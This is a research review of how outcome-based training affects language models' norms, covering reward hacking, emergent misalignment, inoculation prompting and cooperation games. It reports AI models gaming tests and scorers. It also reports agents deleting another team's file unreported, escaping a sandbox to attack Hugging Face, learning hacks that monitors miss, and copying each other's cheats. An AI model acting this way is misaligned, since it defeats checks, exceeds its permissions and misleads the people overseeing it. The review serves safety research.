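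Even where the two models' predictions differed most, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a reader, but they changed the rest of the solution. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recovers the gains by replacing a small number of tokens, and finds that updates concentrate on low-probability tokens.

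The decision to edit a test could likewise depend on a few tokens. Raising the share of responses that edit the test from 1% to 97% adds only about 4.3 to the KL divergence of a response, or about 0.004 per token if the response is 1,000 tokens long. If the opportunity arises in one prompt in 100, the average over all prompts is another 100 times smaller.

By a theorem in *TMS* (2026), a model's average score, on any scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of √(2 × KL divergence) across prompts. If the opportunity to edit arises in one prompt in 100 and the model changes only on those prompts, its average score can change by at most about 0.03. On those prompts alone, the bound is 2.9. Since no score can change by more than 1, the theorem doesn't rule out a complete reversal of the model's conduct there.

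Damage can also stay within one subject. Clay and colleagues gave a model random rewards on just 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, but its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its score for following instructions from 79% to 77%. Testing only those other abilities would have revealed little damage. A test of whether a model still follows a norm after training therefore needs prompts where breaking the norm would have earned a higher reward, especially ones where the honest method fails, and enough attempts at each to catch a rare breach.

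## Reward hacking and whether it spreads to other conduct

Reward hacking puts reward in conflict with norms, because a model earns reward by doing something that the person who set the task would call cheating. Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and the only test is whether "banana" gives 3. A program that returns 3 for every word passes. It earns as much reward as a correct program, and more than a genuine attempt that fails the test because of a bug.

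Someone who wrote that program might have misunderstood the task, so a reward hack isn't always a knowing breach. Tests with written rules help to show whether a breach was knowing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five frontier models cybersecurity exercises and counted an action as cheating if the rules explicitly prohibited it or it went beyond the scope of the exercise. All five cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The news site The Decoder describes two cases that ignorance of the rules can't explain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than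 half of the time.

### How often models cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. These agents are language models that can act through software, for example by running commands and deleting files. Each of 20 models faces 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

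| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking of the best models is uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model with a score of 4% might cheat every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or cheat occasionally in all of them.

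Such uncertainty can't explain the gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8%. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reinforcement learning is an important part of how developers train frontier models. All 20 models have therefore probably had a good deal of outcome training, yet one cheats almost 80 times as often as another. So outcome training doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. The developer doesn't determine the rate either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

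This counts against the simple view that more training on reward weakens norms. It is compatible with the narrower claim that norms weaken where breaking them raises the reward and nothing penalises it. But it barely tests that claim, because Gray Swan compared finished products, and outsiders don't know which loopholes each developer left open or what it penalised. GPT-6.2 Astra might cheat rarely because OpenAI fixed its automatic checks or penalised cheating, or because the model had good examples to learn from.

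A low rate could also mean that some of the cheating has become harder to see. Hu and colleagues warn that if a developer penalises the hacks that a monitor detects, the model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. The compliance inequality implies the same. Hu and colleagues instead propose confining what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then deleting those parameters after training. In small models, this could prevent even hacks that the monitors couldn't detect.

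Researchers have tried several ways to detect reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants hacks in the tasks and uses a program to detect when a model exploits them. AISI relied on an AI monitor and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that models can pass the tests only by cheating. It found that frontier models cheated frequently, and that stronger models generally cheated more.

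*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a similar pattern in chess. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win against a chess program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly. Its predecessor o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Hu and colleagues also cite a June 2025 report by the evaluation group METR as evidence that hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved.

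A difference in tasks may explain why these earlier results seem to conflict with the latest ones, in which some of the strongest models cheat least. In *ImpossibleBench* and the chess experiment, a model could succeed only by cheating, and stronger models are better at finding ways to cheat. On ordinary tasks, stronger models are also more likely to succeed honestly, so they have less to gain from a shortcut. Greater ability could therefore increase cheating on impossible tasks and reduce it on ordinary ones, even if models' willingness to break the rules stayed the same.

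Users also report cheating outside tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat.

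### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compared how two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts before and after training. Each model wrote competing messages based on the same product description, politician's biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred.

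In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate whichever of its own messages had won a majority. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Both versions trained the models on approval without rewarding deception as such, and the instructions told the models to stay truthful. But the audience judged the messages themselves, so a false claim hurt a message's chances only if it put people off.

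GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the version with comments. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
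| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The largest gain in popularity came with the largest rise in falsehoods. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media almost tripled, an increase of about three false posts in every hundred. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing, though its source article gave the toll as at least 78. But Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

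The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain was for Llama and the rise was for Qwen. It also reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. That rise appeared in only one of the three checks GPT-4o ran on the sales pitches. In the other two, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales again rose on average, as did populist language in elections. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Populism is a doubtful example of a broken norm, because about a quarter of the untrained models' election messages already contained it and many voters don't object to it. Misrepresenting a product is a much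 clearer breach, and El and Zou note that it may be illegal in the United States.

Training did improve the Llama model's salesmanship, as human participants preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment gives the narrow claim some support, because truthfulness declined in most cases where the reward did not depend on truth. The effect was small, but the training was brief, with one pass through about a thousand examples. El and Zou suggest that real users might reduce the problem, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

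### From cheating to other misconduct

In the examples so far, the models misbehaved in the kind of situation where misbehaviour could earn a reward. A stronger claim is that a model that learns to cheat on code will then behave badly where no reward was ever at stake. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes recent evidence as suggesting that reward hacking generalises widely.

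Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. They first saw it in models trained to write insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that these models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in their training examples. Researchers usually test for it by repeatedly asking the model open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and counting the harmful answers.

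The most relevant evidence on outcome training is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. Dubiński and colleagues report that models in the study that had learned to hack their rewards in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up went on to misbehave more broadly. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence of research sabotage, which has little in common with passing a coding test.

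Anthropic's researchers then gave the models safety training with RLHF, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. This eliminated harmful answers in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained when the models worked as agents. A developer who tested the models only in chats would have concluded that the problem was gone.

A second study from 2025, *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues, used imitation instead of reward, with examples of reward hacking as training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on this data, and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training on matched examples without the hacks didn't have this effect, so the hacks must have caused it, not the extra training. The model never received a reward for hacking, which suggests that learning to hack can cause wider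 misconduct whether the model learns through reward or imitation.

Cheating can also spread between models without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

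These agents could see how others had done, which allows a kind of learning that RLVR leaves out. Payoff-biased copiers should imitate accepted cheats and ignore rejected ones. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". The agents therefore responded to success, but also to simply seeing someone cheat. People do this too, though less strongly, as when participants in Gächter and colleagues' study watched others run the red light.

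The cheating also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Among those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These results show more cheating of a similar kind, but not a spread to lying or sabotage. The cheating also depended on what the agents had read, so the results don't show a lasting change in the models.

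An incident in July 2026 shows that agents can pursue such shortcuts together outside an experiment. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

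### Allowing the shortcut in advance

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from learning unwanted behaviour, such as cheating. During training, the developer adds text to the prompt that asks for the behaviour instead of forbidding it, or that describes the model as the sort that would do it. The developer then leaves this text out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

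Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small Qwen model on Python solutions that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value, much like the vowel counter. Two hidden tests checked whether a solution worked. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only the visible test, the model later hacked less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four prompts, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

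In two experiments, the method left the model less likely to make a general habit of whatever the training prompt mentioned. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the reward-hacking examples, the model gave far fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions, but it still hacked once the sentence was removed. Wichers and colleagues used prompts that described the hack itself, and hacking fell.

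Both papers covered only imitation of examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning by 75–90% with inoculation prompting, and that the company has begun using it in Claude's training.

### An act or a breach

These results bear on what a model learns when it learns to cheat. It might learn only an act, such as returning a fixed value, or it might learn that it is breaking a rule and so become more willing to break others. If it learned only the act, changing the prompt shouldn't affect how it later answers questions about money or gender roles.

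Dubiński and colleagues describe two sets of training examples containing identical insecure code. In one, the model writes the code without warning the user. In the other, the user has asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Only the first set made models misbehave in the standard tests. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from the context, which made writing it a breach of trust only in the first set. According to one explanation, the persona selection model, training shifts the model towards the kind of character who would act as it does in the examples.

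However, inoculation also works when the trained behaviour is speaking Spanish, which breaks no norm. Tan and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't require a concept of a rule. Under the imitation objective given earlier, a response the model already expects teaches it little. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, and the added sentence raises that to 90%. The penalty for the Spanish answer then falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so training pushes the model much less towards speaking Spanish in general.

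Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the small Qwen model, inoculation worked even though none of the prompts brought out any hacking beforehand, so expectation before training can't be the whole explanation.

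Telling the model that it is malicious stopped most of the spread, even though this doesn't give it permission to cheat. A malicious assistant who cheats is still breaking a rule. So permission isn't essential, and it may be enough that the prompt accounts for the bad behaviour, so that training does less to change how the model behaves by default.

Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments makes the idea of a learned breach harder to defend. They trained models to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes harm nobody, but the models began to give some harmful answers to other questions, while models trained to express popular tastes didn't. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models took the odd tastes as a sign of bad intent. The models might instead have learned to say things most people dislike, which would include both praise for bad music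 and cruelty. Either way, training the models to be less typical of people also made their conduct worse.

The safest reading of the experiments is that a model learning to reward hack picks up more than the hack itself. The experiments don't show that it understands a norm as a rule others expect it to follow.

### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Inoculation may leave the misconduct in place but make it depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding details from the training data to their questions. They ran the same test on two other common remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards.

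| Training | Detail added to the test | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% good chats | Request to format the answer as code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | The same | Near 0% | 0.4% |
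| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | A statement that the task is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the comparison between the breach and the favour. When the training prompts made the request legitimate, the model showed no misconduct in the standard tests, but it showed some when a question resembled those prompts. GPT-4o's misconduct rate on the same test was only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models.

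The cue that triggers a behaviour can even be an instruction forbidding it. Dubiński and colleagues used data that leads a model to identify itself as Hitler, and inoculated GPT-4.1 with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but with it they almost always did. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led to the claim in a substantial share of answers. A prohibition should have suppressed the behaviour if the models had learned that it was acceptable only with permission, so they seem to have responded to the instruction's wording rather than to what it allowed.

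Inoculation may leave less misbehaviour behind when it is used during outcome training, because the model then learns from its own responses and usually writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these conditions without using reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When they restored the prompt after training, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's false answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. For a DeepSeek model, the rate was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning.

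A developer can leave the inoculating phrase out of its own prompts, but users may write something similar by chance. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats this as a security risk and tests further training that teaches the model to answer as if the phrase weren't there.

### Artificial loopholes and bad examples

One objection to this evidence is that researchers built many of the environments to be hackable. *ImpossibleBench* removes every honest solution, and the chess program was too strong to beat. These tests show what a model will do when cheating is the only way to succeed, but not how often that situation arises. Models also cheated on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks and, according to users' reports, in everyday use, which partly answers the objection. The objection is harder to answer for the spread to other conduct, because only Anthropic's experiment used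 realistic reinforcement learning.

Another objection is that misconduct can spread without outcome training. Models picked up wider misconduct by imitating insecure code, poisonous recipes and the examples in *School of Reward Hacks*. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave harmful answers when they had to format them as code. So imitation isn't a safe alternative to reward if the people or models being imitated behave badly.

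Outcome training, unlike imitation, can produce bad examples that nobody wrote. Imitation tends to reproduce cheating at roughly the rate in the demonstrations, whereas reward can make an occasional cheat the usual method, as it did in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. A developer can read the demonstrations and remove the bad ones before training, but the hacks a model discovers during reinforcement learning don't exist until training has begun. By the time someone notices them, the model may already have learned from them.

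## How reasoning models behave in cooperation games

The theory predicts that learning from payoffs erodes costly norms, such as contributing in a public goods game, so language models' play in such games is the evidence that most closely matches the prediction. The match is loose because the models aren't trained on these games. Their habits come from earlier training, in which outcome rewards came mostly from mathematics and code. Low cooperation would therefore be relevant to the stronger claim that the effects of outcome training spread to situations where the models were never rewarded.

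Most of the evidence comes from comparing ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

### Less giving with more reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested one ordinary model, GPT-4o. It played one round of the four-player public goods game described earlier, with a pot that doubled, and could contribute either all 100 of its points or none.

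GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. Prompting it to reason in five or six steps first cut the rate by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

The researchers then compared models with and without reasoning from five model families, running 100 trials of each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players could give 100 points to the other, who received double. In two other games, the model could give up some of its own points to take 30 from someone else. In one, the target was a partner who had given nothing in return for the model's gift. In the other, the model was a bystander who had seen one player take points from another.

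| Family (without → with reasoning) | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game | Punished a partner | Punished as a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
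| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

The versions with reasoning cooperated less in every model family. They were also less generous in the dictator game, where one player decides how much of 100 points to give another who has none. But the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning.

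Punishing loses the punisher points, so a model that learns from payoffs should stop doing it too. The results fit this in all five model families for punishing a partner, but in only three for punishing as a bystander. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either game in the table, yet it gave up points to punish in every bystander trial. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. R1 would turn down offers below 22% on average, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-V3. A model that maximised only its own points would accept any offer and never punish, so "calculated greed" is a poor description of R1.

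Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals appear to count only the points a group gained beyond what it would have had if every player had kept everything, and the most a group could gain was 4,000. Each o1 player that replaced a GPT-4o player lowered the group's total. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed.

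GPT-4o then contributed less, and o1 contributed a little more. With two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o was reacting to the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, much as disappointed cooperators in human experiments react to free riders. No training took place between rounds, so the decline isn't payoff learning of the kind RLVR involves. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado add that o1 also cooperated somewhat more when it had more points to give, so it doesn't defect unconditionally.

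### Free riding where others can punish

A longer game gives models a way to enforce cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, a player joined one of two institutions, only one of which let its members reward and punish one another. The player then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions in each institution by 1.6 and shared them equally among that institution's members.

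If all seven players join the same institution, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the player who gave it. Suppose the other six contribute everything. A seventh player that does the same ends with 32 tokens, while one that keeps its tokens ends with

20 + (6 × 20 × 1.6)/7 ≈ 47.4

The free rider gains 15.4 tokens. The gain shrinks to 4 in an institution with two members, and a player who is the only member does better by contributing, because it gets back all 1.6 tokens for each token it puts in. The incentive to free ride is therefore strongest in large institutions.

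Punishment could easily cancel this gain. It costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so if each of the other six players spent 1 token, the free rider would lose 18. A reward costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1, so to cancel the gain with rewards, the group would have to give each contributor over 15 tokens more than it gave the free rider.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices to give 5 or less | Chose the institution with sanctions |
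|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The two other ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, each gave between 14 and 15 tokens and never gave 5 or fewer, so every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that free riding would maximise its own gain because nobody could punish it. The compliance inequality predicts free riding when the chance of a penalty is zero, but o1-mini had itself chosen the institution without penalties.

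o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning increased, so more reasoning did not always reduce giving. However, the figures for its high setting, like those for o1-preview, come from a single run. At that setting, o3-mini earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 (including 20 for sanctions) that each player would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have raised earnings to about 47.5, so punishment reduced earnings by around 11 tokens per player per round.

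The ordinary models sustained cooperation differently from people. Participants in the human experiment on which this design is based gave 18.3 tokens and punished more often than they rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B gave about as much but handed out roughly 17 rewards for every punishment.

### When cooperation pays

In later models, the gap between reasoning and ordinary models largely disappears, because both defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and four models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four social dilemmas. One of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, was run both with and without reasoning. All the 2025 models, including Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, defected consistently in games played only once. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time overall but free-rode in about 80% of public goods games.

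That last figure depends heavily on the instructions, since GPT-4o free-rode in only 4% of Li and Shirado's trials. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points and asked every model except the non-reasoning Gemini to reason step by step. A model that defects under those instructions is following them, so its defection is weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

The more informative part of the experiment changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1. A defector facing a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. They added four kinds of mechanism that can make cooperation the more profitable choice:

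- **Repetition.** After each round, there is an 80% chance of another with the same partner, so a player can expect four more rounds. If defecting ends the partner's cooperation for good, it gains 1 point now and loses about 4 later.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees how its new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both have delegated and defect otherwise.
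- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If each promises to pay the other 2 points for defecting, a player that defects against a cooperator ends with 1 point instead of 2.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates fully). In the last column, models that earn more become more common in the population, following a version of the payoff-biased equation.

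| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection by payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | Almost 100% |

Selecting models by payoff removed what little cooperation there was in the plain games but made cooperation almost universal under three of the mechanisms. This matches the theory's prediction on a small scale, although the selection only chose among finished models and did not change them. When the models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own interest, even when they cooperated. They therefore behaved like payoff learners who comply because it raises their payoff, and their cooperation would probably end if someone removed the mechanism.

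Reputation worked much less well than the other mechanisms, although in theory it can also sustain cooperation. Players were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They failed to respond to incentives, since a good record should have made a partner safer to cooperate with.

### How wording changes generosity

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with people. The models proposed how to split sums of 20 to 200,000 rupees, using instructions from an experiment in Indian villages where people had offered 19% on average in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 (45%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (38%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37%) made the highest average offers, and Kimi K1.5 (6%), DeepSeek-R1 (4%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2%) made the lowest.

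Reasoning doesn't explain this ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, offered 19 times as much as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't one. Ultimatum offers also aren't a pure measure of generosity, because a proposer who fears refusal has a selfish reason to offer more. Five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game, as a strategic player would, and the other five offered less.

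The human benchmark of 19% is also unusually low, since people in ultimatum games typically offer around 40%. This may be because the instructions explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that the smallest offer would then earn the proposer the most. The instructions for the dictator version likewise told the models that giving the minimum would leave them with the most money. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in that version but 28% in Li and Shirado's dictator game, so how generous the model looks can depend on the prompt.

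### Reasoning is not the same as outcome training

Reasoning can lower cooperation without any change in training, so the games don't show that outcome training makes models selfish, even though developers train reasoning models on outcomes. GPT-4o had the same weights when it contributed 96% of the time as when it contributed 33%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B are each a single model whose thinking users can switch on or off, so a difference in training can't explain Qwen's fall from 64% to zero in the public goods game.

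Outcome training might still affect cooperation indirectly, by shaping what a model writes when it reasons. If so, the effect would appear mainly when the model reasons before acting. But Gemini 3 Flash defected even without reasoning, which suggests that this indirect effect cannot fully explain defection. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train all modern models on reasoning that earlier models wrote. In that case, models without a reasoning mode would have learned to defect through imitation.

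When the two models in a pair are separate products, they may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share similar data and foundations, but acknowledge that other differences may exist. Two unrelated models can differ just as sharply in how much they cooperate, even when neither is a reasoning model in this sense. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* studies a game in which a group must pay in before it earns any return. Qwen2.5-7B tended to free-ride, while Llama3-8B cooperated enough to reach the profitable stage.

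A model may also treat the game as a puzzle. Economics textbooks use these games to teach that defecting is the rational choice, and a model trained on problems with known answers might give the textbook answer. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have recognised its task, since in one example printed by Polachek and colleagues it recalled that people in many experiments offer 30–40%. The points are also worth nothing to a model, so keeping them isn't selfish in the way that keeping money is. On this reading, the games measure how a model interprets the question. That would still matter when a model advises people or acts for them, because it could misread a real decision in the same way.

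A model that cooperates less can be closer to human behaviour. People usually start a public goods game by contributing about half of their money, and o1's 20% cooperation rate is closer to that than GPT-4o's 96%. The comparison is rough because the models had to give everything or nothing.

### Following one model through its training

The best way to isolate the effect of training is to test the same model after each stage. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for seven families of small open-weight models. They tested each base model, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table gives average cooperation rates in five of the games.

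| Game | When defecting pays | Base model | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donating to others at a cost | Always | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Sparing a shared resource | Always | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Public goods | Always | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | If someone else volunteers | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | If too few others join | 87% | 76% | 78% |

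"Always" refers to a single round, since players who expect to meet again can have a selfish reason to cooperate. The pattern resembles the theory's distinction between costly and coordinating norms. Cooperation fell least in the last game, where joining benefits a player as long as enough others join. But most of the drop came with the demonstrations, which are a form of imitation, and this counts against outcome training as the main cause.

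The averages are also hard to interpret because three of the seven base models contributed about 99% of the time in the public goods game whatever the return. This suggests that they were hardly taking the payoffs into account, and a habit such as picking the first option listed could produce the same figures. In those three families, average contributions fell to 37% after training on demonstrations and 23% after the last stage. In the other four, they rose from 28% to 38% and then to 47%. Part of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from models starting to respond to the rules of the game, although those four families also became less cooperative in the donation game, where their average fell from 23% to 13%.

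Seeing a longer history also reduced cooperation more after post-training. When the models could see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after the last training stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that each player cooperates less after a partner defects, and that the record of this then discourages both from cooperating. But the models weren't calculating their interests very carefully. In a separate test of the public goods game, they contributed 74% of the time when told that the current round was the last, and 73% when told that another was almost certain.

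Only two of the model families show the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. DeepSeekMath fits the claim that outcome training reduces cooperation. Its contributions in the public goods game fell from 99% to 36% after training on demonstrations, and then to 4% after GRPO training on mathematics. In the game where joining is worthwhile if enough others join, the GRPO training lowered cooperation only from 82% to 75%.

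Results for Nemotron-Cascade, an NVIDIA model built on a Qwen base model, suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues tested it after each stage of a longer training sequence, averaging results across the same five games.

| Latest stage of training | Cooperation in a single decision | Cooperation over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 46% |
| Demonstrations | 40% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 39% |
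| Following instructions | 67% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 54% |
| Code | 61% | 53% |

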